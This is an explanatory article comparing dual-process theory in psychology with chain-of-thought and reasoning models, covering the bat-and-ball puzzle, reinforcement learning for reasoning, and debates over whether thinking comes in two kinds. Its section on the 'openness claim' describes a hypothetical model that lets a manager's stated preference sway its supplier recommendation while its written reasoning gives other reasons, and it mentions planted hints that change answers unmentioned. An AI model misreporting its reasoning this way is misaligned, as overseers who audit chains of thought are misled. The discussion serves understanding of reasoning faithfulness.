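# System 1 and System 2 as an analogy for chain-of-thought and reasoning models

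## What dual-process theory says and how a reasoning model works

Dual-process theory is a family of psychological theories that divide human thinking into two kinds, popularly called System 1 and System 2. System 1 is autonomous, fast and intuitive, while System 2 is slow and deliberate. A reasoning model is a language model (a neural network that produces text) trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write out a long stretch of working before it answers. AI researchers often liken a model's immediate answer to System 1 and its written working to System 2.

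### The bat and the ball

The stock illustration of the theory is a piece of school arithmetic. A bat and a ball together cost 1.10 dollars, and the bat costs 1 dollar more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? To most people "10 cents" comes at once, and it is wrong. Call the ball's price *b*. The bat then costs *b* + 1.00, so

*b* + (*b* + 1.00) = 1.10
2*b* = 0.10
*b* = 0.05

The ball costs 5 cents and the bat costs $1.05. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

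The puzzle first appears in a paper by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick. They thought 10 cents tempts people because 1.10 dollars splits naturally into 1 dollar and 10 cents, and because 10 cents is about the right size for the answer. They concluded that people check their first thoughts only lightly. *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited* (2018), a blog post about the puzzle, quotes their explanation and conclusion, and cites a meta-analysis of 118 studies in which only 32 percent of answers were correct.

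Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, made the puzzle the first item of a three-item test. Another item concerns a patch of lily pads that doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days. Asked how long the patch took to cover half the lake, people want to say 24 days, but the answer is 47. Frederick contrasts such items with finding the square root of 19,163, where no number comes to mind and a person can answer only by knowing a procedure and having the patience to carry it out.

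The final answer to a problem doesn't show whether a wrong intuition came first. Frederick had several kinds of evidence that it does. The most common wrong answer by far is 10 cents. In the margins of the test papers, he often found 10 cents crossed out beside 5 cents, and never the reverse. People who answered 10 cents guessed that 92 percent of others would solve the problem, while those who answered 5 cents guessed 62 percent, presumably because they had noticed the trap. People also do much better on a problem that has the same algebra but no tempting split: a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents, and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel, so the bagel costs 12 cents. The crossings-out are the most direct evidence, but they show only that some people who got the answer right had considered the wrong one first, not that everybody does. Later experiments have made that distinction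 important.

Frederick gave the test to 3,428 people, mostly university students. A third of them got none of the three items right, and 17 percent got all three. Even at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which had the best scores, just under half got all three right.

### Kahneman's two characters

Most readers know the theory from Kahneman's bestseller *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). In its first chapter, reprinted in *Scientific American* as *Of 2 Minds*, Kahneman uses System 1 for whatever the mind does automatically and quickly, with little effort and no feeling of control. His examples include hearing hostility in a voice, answering 2 + 2, and, for a chess master, spotting a strong move. System 1 therefore includes both instinct and skills that long practice has made automatic. System 2 covers activities that need attention and go badly without it, such as filling out a tax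 form or counting the letter *a* on a page.

Kahneman's example of slow thinking is working out 17 × 24. Most people see at once that it is a multiplication problem and that 123 cannot be the answer, but the exact answer does not come to mind. To get it, they must recall the method they learned at school and carry out the steps in order while remembering the intermediate results. Their pupils widen with the effort and shrink again when they reach the answer, 408, or give up.

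In Kahneman's story of how the systems interact, System 1 constantly produces impressions and impulses, and System 2 usually accepts them with little effort or change. System 2 does more when System 1 has no answer, as with 17 × 24, or when something surprising happens. In this story, "10 cents" is a System 1 suggestion that System 2 accepted because nothing about it seemed wrong.

Kahneman stresses that the two systems are "fictitious characters". Neither resides in a particular part of the brain, and he intends sentences like "System 2 calculates products" as descriptions, not explanations. That sentence is shorthand for several observations about people: mental arithmetic is voluntary, takes effort, should not be done while turning left into dense traffic, and goes with dilated pupils and a faster heartbeat. Anyone who applies the label to a machine has to decide which of these observations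 carry over, since the physical ones cannot.

### Defining features and mere correlates

Psychologists who work on dual-process theory use a stricter version of it. Keith Stanovich introduced the names System 1 and System 2 but had given them up by 2013. In *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, Evans and Stanovich (2013) explain that the names wrongly suggest two particular systems in the brain, when many different processes run automatically. They prefer the terms Type 1 and Type 2 processing. Theorists had attached long lists of attributes to the two types, and Evans and Stanovich separate the few features that define each type from the larger number that usually accompany it.

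| | Type 1 (intuitive) | Type 2 (reflective) |
|---|---|---|
| **Defining** | Can do without working memory | Cannot do without working memory |
| | Runs by itself once triggered (autonomous) | Simulates what might be the case (cognitive decoupling) |
| **Typical correlates** | Fast | Slow |
| | High capacity | Limited capacity |
| | Parallel | Serial |
| | Nonconscious | Conscious |
| | Biased responses | Normatively correct responses |
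| | Tied to context | Abstract |
| | Automatic | Controlled |
| | Associative | Rule-based |
| | Decisions from experience | Decisions from weighing consequences |
| | Independent of cognitive ability | Correlated with cognitive ability |

Working memory holds a small amount of information in mind while a person works on it. Its capacity varies from person to person and correlates strongly with measured intelligence. An autonomous process runs whenever its trigger appears and needs no directed attention. For example, an adult who reads "2 + 2" cannot help thinking of 4.

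In the table, "cognitive decoupling" means supposing something without believing it, and keeping the supposition separate from one's picture of how things are. Someone who thinks "say the ball is 10 cents; then the bat is $1.10 and the two together are $1.20, which is too much" is decoupling, because they treat the price of 10 cents as a hypothesis while they check it. Evans and Stanovich hold that all hypothetical thinking depends on this ability, and that it is why Type 2 processing demands so much working memory.

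The attributes in the lower part of the table are what people usually mean by fast and slow thinking, but none of them is enough to identify a process as Type 1 or Type 2. Evans and Stanovich call it a fallacy to infer from speed alone that a process is Type 1. They also reject accuracy as a test, because intuition can be right and deliberation can go wrong. Intuition does well in what they call benign environments, which contain useful cues that a person has had long practice with. It does badly in hostile environments, where such cues are missing or somebody has arranged them to mislead, as advertisers do. The bat-and-ball problem is a hostile environment by that standard.

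They also separate types of processing from what they call modes. A person can do the algebra of the puzzle carefully, hastily or anywhere in between, and all of it counts as Type 2. Modes vary by degree, while the types are supposed to differ in kind. This distinction matters for a comparison with machines because "more thinking" and "a different kind of thinking" are separate claims, and evidence for one need not support the other.

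### Which comes first

Theorists also disagree about how the two kinds of processing combine. Evans and Stanovich, like Kahneman, favour a default-interventionist model, in which intuition supplies an answer first and that answer stands unless deliberation replaces it. People often don't deliberate, because working memory is limited and they tend to save effort.

One proposal is that whether System 2 steps in depends on a feeling of rightness, the sense of confidence that arrives with the first answer. Ball and Richardson (2025), in *Metareasoning*, apply this to the bat-and-ball problem. On their account, "10 cents" comes to everyone by default, and people who feel it is right write it down. Only those who feel it is slightly off begin to analyse the problem and have a chance of reaching 5 cents. This feeling can be misleading. Evans and Stanovich cite experiments in which confident people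 spent less time rethinking their answers, even on tasks where confidence has no relation to accuracy.

The psychologist Steven Sloman and others have defended a parallel model, in which both kinds of processing start as soon as the problem appears. A person is drawn to "10 cents" while starting the algebra, and has to resolve the conflict if the two lead to different answers. This model needs nothing to switch deliberation on, but it implies that people deliberate about every problem, even finding half of 100 dollars. De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, describes a further difficulty, which Evans and Stanovich also raise. If people have to wait for the slow process before they can act, the quick one's speed is useless, but if they don't wait, they have no way to know whether the quick answer was sound.

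The two models are more similar than their names suggest. De Neys points out that in the default-interventionist model, too, intuition keeps running after deliberation begins. The difference is that this model starts with a phase of intuition alone, so its defenders need to explain how that phase ends. De Neys thinks they have not done so, and his objection is part of a wider dispute over whether dual-process theory is sound at all.

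### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Software first splits the question into tokens, so "1.10" might become "1", "." and "10". The network converts each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a fixed series of layers, often several dozen. In each layer, an operation called attention updates each token's list using the lists of earlier tokens, and a second operation then transforms each list separately. After the last layer, the network scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next token. One run from input to next-token prediction is called a forward pass.

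The scores then become probabilities. If *z*(*w*) is the score of token *w*, its probability is

*p*(*w*) = exp(*z*(*w*) / *T*) / Σ exp(*z*(*v*) / *T*)

where the sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary and *T*, the temperature, is a setting that the operator chooses. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, a step that goes by the name of sampling. With *T* close to zero it almost always draws the token with the highest score, and with a larger *T* the same question can get different answers on different runs. It then adds the new token to the end of the text, and the network runs again on the longer text. A reply of 200 tokens takes 200 rounds of this.

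For a given network and length of text, every round takes about the same amount of computation. A standard design needs roughly two arithmetic operations for each of its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), plus more for attention, which grow with the length of the text so far. A network with 10 billion parameters therefore needs about 20 billion operations per token, before attention. The amount is the same whether the text ends in "2 + 2 =" or "17 × 24 =". Some networks use only some of their parameters for each token, but the number they use is normally fixed too.

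A single forward pass can compute only so much, so it matters that a model can produce other tokens before the answer. A chain of thought is text that the model writes before its answer, and like all its output, it becomes input for later passes. If the text so far includes "2*b* = 0.10, so *b* =", the next pass only has to halve 0.10. Without those tokens, a single pass would have to get from the wording of the puzzle to the price. The software keeps some of the network's internal results from earlier passes to save time, but the existing tokens fully determine them. Each pass adds one token to the next pass's input.

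A chain can also do harm. Write *q* for the question, *c* for a chain and *a* for an answer. The probability that the model ends with *a* is then

*p*(*a* | *q*) = Σ *p*(*c* | *q*) · *p*(*a* | *q*, *c*)

with the sum running over all the chains the model might write. Chains that set up the right equation make 5 cents very likely. A chain that begins with "the bat costs 1 dollar" makes 10 cents likely, and unless a later token reverses the slip, everything after it builds on the mistake.

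### Asking for steps and training for them

The simplest way to get a chain of thought is to tell the model to work step by step, or to put a few worked solutions before the question. The model then continues in the same style, without any change to its parameters. Its training text included a great deal of worked arithmetic, and the prompt makes that kind of text more probable.

Training changes a reasoning model's parameters so that it writes a long chain of thought without being asked. *From System 1 to System 2* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such models, contrasts "foundational" models such as GPT-4o with early reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1. Foundational models can also write chains of thought, as the survey notes, but reasoning models try several approaches in theirs, check earlier steps, and often write phrases like "Wait", "Hold on" and "Alternatively".

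In reinforcement learning, a system makes attempts, receives a score, or reward, for each, and changes so as to score higher. In a simple version for reasoning, developers collect problems whose answers a program can check, and the model writes several complete attempts at each. Suppose five of its eight attempts at the bat-and-ball problem end in 5 cents and earn a reward of 1, while three end in 10 cents and earn 0. The average reward is 0.625. Each successful attempt is 0.375 above the average, so the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make its tokens more probable, including those in the chain of thought. The tokens in each failed attempt become less probable, because its reward is 0.625 below the average. Over many problems, habits that tend to lead to correct answers become more common, even if nobody set out to teach them. Li and colleagues cite DeepSeek's report on R1 for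 the observation that exploratory behaviour emerges by itself in large-scale training of this kind.

In this scheme the reward depends only on the final answer, so a chain that makes a mistake and recovers by luck gets the same reward as a flawless one. Developers can instead use a process reward model, a second model that scores each step. This gives more detailed feedback and can catch errors in the middle of a chain, but it requires the second model to be able to tell good steps from bad ones.

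### The puzzle in both modes

Suppose we give the same model the bat-and-ball problem twice. The first time, we tell it to reply with only a number of cents. The network processes the few dozen tokens of the question and scores the possible next tokens at the last position. "5" and "10" probably both score high, and the software samples one of them. The answer is the first thing the model writes, so no intermediate step appears in the text.

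The second time, the model can write at any length. It might start with 10 cents, write "Wait", work out that the bat would then cost 1.10 dollars and the pair 1.20, set up 2*b* = 0.10 and finish with 5 cents. If this takes 150 tokens where the bare answer took one, the model has gone through about 150 times as many rounds of prediction. Each round used the same network with the same parameters, and only the input text differed.

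On paper, the second run looks very much like Frederick's crossed-out 10 beside a 5. The original puzzle is a poor test, though, because it has circulated for over twenty years, usually with its solution. A model that immediately answers "5 cents" may just be completing a familiar passage. The banana and bagel problem is also unsuitable because its numbers don't suggest a tempting wrong answer. A better test keeps the tempting wrong answer but changes the prices. If the pair costs 1.30 dollars and the difference is still 1 dollar, the tempting answer is 30 cents and the right one is 15 cents.

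## How the analogy came into AI and the four claims it makes

### Search and logic as the slow half

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players at the board game Go. The following January, as Fortune (2017) reported, Kahneman described AI as mimicking the intuitive skills of System 1. He found this remarkable because he thought System 2, which works more by logic, was much easier to program. AlphaGo's neural networks judged moves and positions intuitively, but the program also searched through possible continuations before it played.

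Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, gave those two parts separate labels. Their program plays Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges with stones. A network that picks a move without looking ahead is their analogue of System 1. Their analogue of System 2 is a tree search, an ordinary program that plays out thousands of simulated games from the current position. At each point in a simulation, the search tries the move with the highest score:

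score = *r*/*n* + *c* · √(log *N* / *n*) + *w* · *π*/(*n* + 1)

Here *n* is the number of simulations that have tried the move, *r* is their total reward, and *N* is the number that have passed through the position. The network gives the move probability *π*, and *c* and *w* are constants. The first term favours moves that have done well, and the second favours moves that have been tried less often. The third favours moves that the network rates as probable, but it shrinks as more simulations try the move. With *w* at 100, the paper's value, a move with a *π* of 0.5 gets a bonus of 5 after nine simulations but only 0.05 after 999.

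The search also shapes the network, which trains on the moves the search prefers. Anthony and colleagues compare this to a player whose intuitions improve with repeated deep study. One network trained this way, playing without lookahead, won 87 of 162 games against the search it had learned to imitate. A search guided by such a network won 97 percent of games against an unguided search, whereas an unguided search with twice as many simulations won only 56 percent.

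By the end of 2019, deliberation seemed to be the missing part of AI. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks), gave a lecture that year at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. His slides, *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning* (Bengio, 2019), labelled System 1 "Current DL" and System 2 "Future DL". He wanted networks to learn deliberation themselves, with attention selecting a few concepts at a time to form something like a conscious thought. He did not want to add a logic program to a network, because he thought rule-based AI learned inefficiently and handled uncertainty badly.

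Others placed System 2 outside the neural network. Booch, Fabiano and colleagues (2020), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI*, drew what they called a "very loose parallel" between System 1 and machine learning, and between System 2 and logic, search and planning. They noted that the parallel breaks down even for System 1, which in humans has some grasp of causality and common sense that they thought machine learning lacked. They also asked whether a machine's System 2 should work one step at a time, as a person's does, or whether that is a human limitation that engineers needn't copy.

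Nye, Tessler and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Coherence and Consistency in Neural Sequence Models with Dual-System, Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, used the analogy to explain a language model's mistakes. They gave OpenAI's GPT-3 the bat-and-ball problem, and it gave the famous wrong answer, 10 cents. When they raised the total to 1.20, 1.30 and 1.70 dollars, it answered 20, 30 and 70 cents, so it was not merely repeating that answer. To reduce such mistakes, they added a small symbolic program that kept track of facts in a story. If Daniel has picked up the apple and GPT-3 proposes that Mary drops it, the program rejects the sentence and GPT-3 must propose another. Across 50 generated stories, the program rejected 53 percent of the proposed sentences. GPT-3 also did part of the System 2 work, since it translated each sentence into commands that the program could check.

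### Text as the slow half

The System 1 and System 2 labels entered work on chain-of-thought in 2022, when *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) called single-step tasks "system-1" and slow, multi-step tasks "system-2". They added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, let the model write, and then fed its text back to it with a request for the final answer. Accuracy rose from 17.7 to 78.7 percent on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, but fell from 68.8 to 64.6 percent on a set of commonsense questions. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) suggested that the context, meaning the text so far, can act as an external short-term memory, which might explain how text could serve as deliberation. In Evans and Stanovich's terms, the context would stand in for working memory.

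*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) falls between the two arrangements. It describes a language model's token-by-token choices as reminiscent of System 1 and sets out to add a System 2 that compares alternatives and backtracks. One of its tests was the Game of 24, where a player must combine four numbers to make 24. For example, 4, 9, 10 and 13 can be combined as (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). The model proposes several first equations, then rates whether the numbers left after each one can still reach 24. An ordinary search program keeps the five best candidates and prompts the model for the next equation, until three equations complete the solution. The network therefore generates both the thoughts and the judgements as text, while a program outside it selects which thoughts to pursue.

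GPT-4 solved 74 percent of 100 fairly hard games with this method, 4 percent with an ordinary chain of thought, and 7.3 percent when it answered directly. About 60 percent of the ordinary chains had gone wrong by the end of the first equation. So for Yao and colleagues, an ordinary chain of thought still lacked the planning they associated with System 2.

Two years later, the chain of thought had become the standard example of System 2. Li and colleagues count logic programs and tree search as early System 2 technologies that prepared the way for reasoning models. *A Survey of Test-Time Compute* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines a System-1 model as one that responds without showing any intermediate process, and a System-2 model as one that explicitly generates its reasoning. It classes a plain chain of thought as "weak" System 2, which repeated attempts, self-correction and tree search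 make stronger. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Augment AI & Human Behaviour* (2025) describes the same history as a move from external tools, such as Tree of Thoughts, to slow thinking that developers train into the model.

People in the AI industry still use the terms System 1 and System 2, but they don't agree on how to apply them. *AI shifts toward 'slow thinking' as agent era approaches* (Lee, 2026) reported in July that Ed Chi, a vice president of research at Google DeepMind, saw the move from System 1 to System 2 as AI's next milestone. In October, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) called language models "quintessential System 2 machines" because they write token by token. It reserves System 1 for models that return a label or a score in one pass or a few. By its figures, these models typically take 10 to 70 milliseconds, compared with half a second to five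 seconds for a language model. Whether a chatbot counts as System 1 or System 2 therefore depends on whether it is compared with a reasoning model or a spam filter. Used this way, the names indicate little more than relative speed, which Evans and Stanovich reject as a test of the two types.

The move from search to text changed what the analogy assumes. In the Hex program, the neural network and the tree search were different kinds of processing because someone had built them separately. An engineer could also see why the tree search preferred a move from its counts of simulations and rewards, just as Nye and colleagues could see which fact a rejected sentence contradicted. When one network writes both the quick answer and the long reasoning, its design doesn't guarantee that the two involve different kinds of processing or that the reasoning shows why the network chose its answer. Researchers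 have to find out whether either is true.

### Four claims

People who call a chain of thought System 2 may mean any of four things. One is the effort claim, that problems requiring more mental effort from people also draw longer chains of thought from a model. For example, 17 × 24 should draw a longer chain than 2 + 2. No such claim was made for the Hex program, since its search normally ran 10,000 simulations for every move, easy or hard.

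The kind claim is that immediate answers and chains of thought come from two different kinds of processing. It adds to the effort claim only if one kind has a feature that the other lacks and that doesn't come in degrees. Ji and colleagues' scale from weak to strong System 2 is hard to reconcile with the kind claim, unless there is a sharp break somewhere below "weak".

According to the correction claim, immediate answers make intuitive errors and longer reasoning corrects them. "Intuitive" restricts the errors to tempting ones, such as 30 cents when the bat and ball cost 1.30 dollars. A model that answers 41 cents has made an error, but no intuition explains it. As for correction, let *p* be the share of immediate answers that are right, *g* the share of wrong ones that longer reasoning repairs, and *h* the share of right ones that it spoils. Accuracy after reasoning is then

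*p*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *p*)*g*

and this exceeds *p* only if (1 − *p*)*g* > *ph*. If 80 percent of immediate answers are right and reasoning spoils a tenth of those, it must repair more than 40 percent of the wrong ones to do any good overall. A model that already answers well therefore has more to lose from second thoughts.

The openness claim is that the deliberation that determines the answer is written out where others can read it. Psychology doesn't support this, because a person's deliberation is private and other people get only a report of it. Kahneman was sceptical of such reports. Notes on a podcast interview, Bytecasts' *Daniel Kahneman on AI*, quote him as saying that people's reasons mostly have little to do with why they believe things. The claim comes instead from language models, whose chain of thought is text that later passes take as input. Ji and colleagues come close to assuming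 the claim when they class a model as System 2 for displaying its reasoning, but a model can display reasoning that did not determine its answer.

Each claim would need evidence of a different sort.

| Claim | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| **Effort** | Chain length rises with people's solving times or ratings of effort, even among problems with equally long wording | Chains run long on problems people find easy, or length depends mainly on how developers trained the model |
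| **Kind** | One change inside the network ruins chains of thought but spares immediate answers, and another does the opposite | The same internal mechanisms produce both, and performance changes smoothly as chains get longer |
| **Correction** | On new trick problems, immediate answers cluster on the tempting number, and the same model gets the right one after writing more | Immediate errors show no pull towards the tempting number, or longer chains spoil as many answers as they repair |
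| **Openness** | When an experimenter alters a written step, the answer changes as the step's meaning would suggest | The answer survives the alteration, or a planted hint changes the answer and the text never mentions it |

Testing the claim that the two modes differ in kind requires finding damage to the network that ruins chains but spares single-token answers, and other damage that does the reverse. The first result alone is ambiguous because a chain of 150 tokens has more chances to go wrong than a single token, so damage might ruin chains first even if the same processing produced both.

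### How the claims come apart

Suppose a manager asks a model to choose between two suppliers, each with a dozen charges, and mentions liking the first. Without written working, the model gets the totals wrong. With it, the model gets them right and finds they are nearly equal. It then recommends the first supplier, citing reliable delivery and never mentioning the manager's remark. If it recommends the second supplier when we delete that remark and change nothing else, the remark changed its choice. The model needed its chain of thought to get the arithmetic right, but still misdescribed why it chose the first supplier.

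A model can also make its reasoning fully visible without correcting a mistake. This would happen if it wrote that the bat costs 1 dollar, which leaves 10 cents for the ball, and that text really did produce its answer.

The effort claim and the kind claim are also independent. If a model used a single process and repeated it more often on harder problems, the effort claim would be true and the kind claim false. A model could also have two distinct kinds of processing, but its developers might have penalised long chains so heavily in training that length no longer tracked difficulty. Correction does not require two kinds of processing either. Someone who counts a jar of coins twice can catch a mistake, although the second count is the same activity as the first.

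### A label, a design idea and a basis for prediction

Not everyone who uses the analogy is committed to these claims. "System 2" can just be a label for a model writing out its working before it answers. Such a label can confuse readers, but experiments can't refute it. Ji and colleagues' definition is a label of this kind, and so is Roitman's opposite usage.

Others use the analogy as a source of designs. Anthony and colleagues took from it the idea that a fast guesser and a slow searcher could train each other. The resulting program won games of Hex, and its success doesn't depend on whether human thought has two systems. Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* that a program built with two systems gains no "additional scientific validity from psychology", and that the distinction is worth only what it does for the program. They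 also draw the line in a different place, between reinforcement-learning agents that react from trained habit and agents that plan with a model of the world. The Behavioural Insights Team likewise recommends psychology as a lens for designers and warns against treating it as a blueprint. IBM still pursues the older arrangement of separate parts. In its SOFAI design, described in Brodsky's *Can AI learn to second-guess itself?*, language models can serve as the fast solvers and symbolic programs often do the slow work.

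The four claims have to be true only when someone uses the analogy to predict what a model will do. Li and colleagues come close to making such a prediction when they say that System 2 mitigates the biases of System 1 and present reasoning models as more accurate and rational because they work step by step. A hospital that switched to a reasoning model because it expected fewer snap misdiagnoses would be relying on the correction claim. If it also expected the model to write more about the cases that doctors find hard, it would be relying on the effort claim too. If it planned to audit diagnoses by reading the chains of thought, it would need the openness claim to be true, which a good record of correct diagnoses could not establish.

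## Does human thinking come in two kinds?

Comparing a chain of thought with System 2 assumes that people have something like a System 2. Many psychologists doubt this, or think the popular account describes System 2 badly. Psychologists disagree about whether the features that supposedly mark each kind of thinking occur together, whether a single process could produce both intuitive and deliberate answers, and whether deliberation can reach any answer that intuition can't.

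### Features that come apart

Critics of dual-process theory focus on four features of a mental process: whether the person is aware of it, intends it, can control it, and has to make an effort. If each feature is either present or absent, there are 16 possible combinations. The simplest version of the theory sorts all thinking into only two of these, System 1 with none of the features and System 2 with all four.

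The bat-and-ball answer doesn't fit either description. People who think "10 cents" intended to produce an answer in the sense that they were trying to find the price of the ball, and the number probably wouldn't have occurred to them if they had been counting the vowels in the question. But they had no control over the answer, because they didn't choose that number and couldn't have stopped it from coming to mind. They are aware of the answer but not of how they got it.

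Intuitive answers are not always vague, either. In *Slower is not always better*, a study of Frederick's test, 259 of the 274 wrong answers to the bat-and-ball problem were the same tempting one. *Enriching Psychological Research by Exploring the Source and Nature of Noise* points out that dual-process theorists identify intuition by its speed, autonomy and lack of control, which leaves open whether intuitive answers vary or agree.

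The psychologists Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul raised this kind of objection in 2009. Evans and Stanovich quote them as wondering whether the paired characteristics are "uniquely and perfectly correlated". Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer counted six pairs of features, which gives 64 combinations, and objected that the theory allows only two.

Evans and Stanovich accept that the features often don't occur together, but they doubt that any theory in psychology could pass a test that allows only two of 64 possible combinations. They think the misunderstanding came from tables like the one Stanovich published in 1999, which collected features from about a dozen theories to bring some order to the field. Readers took the table as a list of requirements. Evans and Stanovich argue that a theorist can establish two types of processing with just one feature, provided that it is present in every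 process of one type and absent from all processes of the other.

In a 2018 paper, which they summarise in *The Insidious Number Two* (2018), David Melnikoff and John Bargh argued that nobody had shown awareness, intention, effort and control to correlate at all, let alone align perfectly. They also saw good reasons to expect no correlation, and thought the features themselves were incoherent. Their later commentary, *Hoist by Its Own Petard* (2023), lists processes that are fast but intentional, fast but demanding, or spontaneous but effortful. They want psychologists to drop the two types and study each feature separately, for example by asking how much time and effort a given kind of problem takes.

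Pennycook, De Neys and colleagues, including Evans and Stanovich, replied for the defenders in *The Mythical Dual-Process Typology* (2018). They said that Melnikoff and Bargh had attacked assumptions that specialists had already rejected, and that a dual-process theory could rest on a single dichotomy. Melnikoff and Bargh answered that hardly anyone else had rejected those assumptions. They quoted recent papers by members of this group that still described Type 1 processes as fast and autonomous and Type 2 processes as slow and demanding. They added that a theory with one defining feature and no correlates would predict nothing.

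That last charge goes too far. Biologists can define mammals as animals that feed their young on milk and then investigate how many of them have fur. Similarly, Evans and Stanovich can define Type 2 processing by its use of working memory and then test whether it is slow or accurate. They predict, for example, that more intelligent people will answer correctly more often when a problem is hard, past experience doesn't supply the solution and people are motivated to get it right. But if Melnikoff and Bargh are right that nobody has measured how far awareness, intention, effort and control occur together, much of the popular description of the two systems is guesswork.

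### One process or two

Even if the features did occur together, a single process might explain them. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer argued in 2011 that intuitive and deliberate judgments both follow rules. In the bat-and-ball problem, "subtract the round number from the total" is a rule that gives 10 cents, and the rules of algebra give 5 cents. A person could have one system with many rules, some easier to apply than others.

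Evans and Stanovich agree that both kinds of judgment follow rules, but they don't think this shows that the two work in the same way. Anything a computer can model follows rules in some sense. A pocket calculator and a spelling checker both follow rules, for example, but they work differently.

The two sides also interpret the same experiments differently. In 1983 Evans and two colleagues gave people short arguments and asked whether each conclusion followed from its premises. One argument was that no addictive things are inexpensive, and some cigarettes are inexpensive, so some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow. The premises show only that some cigarettes are not addictive, so cigarettes could still be the only addictive things. Most people accepted the argument anyway. Very few accepted another argument with the same form: no millionaires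 are hard workers, and some rich people are hard workers, so some millionaires are not rich.

| Share of people who accepted the argument | Valid | Invalid |
|---|---|---|
| **Believable conclusion** | 89% | 71% |
| **Unbelievable conclusion** | 56% | 10% |

Validity and believability both affected whether people accepted an argument. When the conclusion was unbelievable, people accepted valid arguments 46 percentage points more often than invalid ones. Invalid arguments were accepted 61 points more often if their conclusions were believable. Psychologists call this tendency to favour believable conclusions belief bias.

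Kruglanski and Gigerenzer see only a conflict between two rules here. Evans and Stanovich concede that the conflict alone shows only that two things influence the answer, possibly within one process. They rely instead on experiments that hinder deliberation. When people have to hurry or hold something else in mind, belief influences their answers more and logic influences them less. If these conditions simply made the task harder, Evans and Stanovich would expect people to guess, which would push all four figures in the table towards 50 percent and weaken both influences.

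But Hayes, Stephens and Dunn (2023) argue in *Unifying Theories of Reasoning and Decision Making* that a single process could also produce that pattern. They propose that people accumulate evidence for each possible answer and respond when one of them reaches a threshold. A believable conclusion gives "valid" a head start, and people who are short of time lower the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10 units and the head start is 3. A believable conclusion then needs 7 more units and an unbelievable one needs 10, so the believable one needs 70 percent as much evidence. If time pressure lowers the threshold to 5, they need 2 and 5, and the figure falls to 40 percent. Belief therefore counts for more when people hurry, although the process hasn't changed. Psychologists have mostly tested such models on simple perceptual decisions, but Hayes and colleagues cite some successes with complex ones.

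The effect of hurrying is also less consistent than Evans and Stanovich suggest. Schubert, Ferreira and colleagues (2021) cite one experiment in which showing problems for less time did not increase belief bias, and another in which extra time may have made people rely on belief more. Thompson and colleagues (2018) describe work in which people under a very tight deadline gave answers consistent with logic and probability.

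Evans and Stanovich also cite brain scans, which show activity in parts of the right prefrontal cortex that researchers associate with deliberate control when people follow logic over belief, and in other areas when they follow belief. Most people who answer correctly can explain how they did it, but Evans and Stanovich know of nobody who has explained a wrong answer by citing a known bias, such as accepting a conclusion because it was believable. They also report that people of high cognitive ability resist belief bias better than others, but only when told to reason logically.

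Most of this is compatible with one system that sometimes works harder. A person with more capacity could use more demanding rules, and instructions could give them a reason to. The brain scans are harder to explain this way. Evans and Stanovich cite the neuroscientist Matthew Lieberman, who argued that a single process working harder should produce more activity in the same brain regions. The studies he reviewed found activity in different regions. However, Lieberman divided thinking into conscious and nonconscious, a distinction that Evans and Stanovich call questionable.

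Another argument for a single process is that thinking varies by degree, since people can be more or less reflective. Evans and Stanovich answer that these are differences of mode, not of type. Questionnaires that ask how much people enjoy thinking, or how willing they are to consider other views, measure modes of Type 2 processing. Stanovich divides Type 2 processing into two levels: the capacity to hold a supposition apart from what one believes, which intelligence tests measure, and the inclination to use that capacity. A highly intelligent person who seldom questions a first thought can therefore still answer "10 cents". People differ by degree in how often they override their intuitions, but this doesn't show that intuition and deliberation themselves differ only by degree.

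This is a fair reply, but it makes the theory hard to test, because a defender can attribute any gradual difference to modes. The defining feature also looks gradual. Evans and Stanovich say in one place that Type 1 processes make "minimal demands" on working memory, and demands can range from minimal to heavy. De Neys notes that the theory gives no cut-off, in seconds or in memory load, beyond which a process counts as deliberation. He signed the 2018 letter defending dual-process theory, but five years later he wrote that no empirical evidence favours a difference in kind over a difference of degree. He doubts that anyone can settle the question and thinks little depends on it.

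### Answers that only deliberation can reach

De Neys's own objection applies whether thinking consists of one process or two. It is an objection to exclusivity, the assumption many theorists make that some responses come only from deliberation and never from intuition. The assumption concerns problems where intuition and deliberation should favour different answers, not easy questions like 2 + 2. For instance, a player wins a prize for drawing a red marble and can draw from a tray of 10 marbles with 1 red or a tray of 100 with 9 red. The small tray offers a 10 percent chance and the large one 9 percent, but people often prefer the large one because it has more red marbles. On the usual account, only deliberation can lead a player to compare the ratios and choose the small tray.

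Theorists have made the same assumption about morality, where deliberation supposedly enables people to accept one death to save five lives. They have also made it about cooperation. Some hold that people need deliberation to restrain selfish impulses, while others hold that people are intuitively generous and become selfish when they deliberate.

These theorists had evidence, since people who give the supposedly deliberate answer tend to take longer and score higher on tests of cognitive ability. *Slower is not always better* found that the correct answer to the bat-and-ball problem, 5 cents, took people longer than the answer of 10 cents. But the delay doesn't show that people first had to reject 10 cents, because they might have thought of 5 cents immediately and then spent the time checking it.

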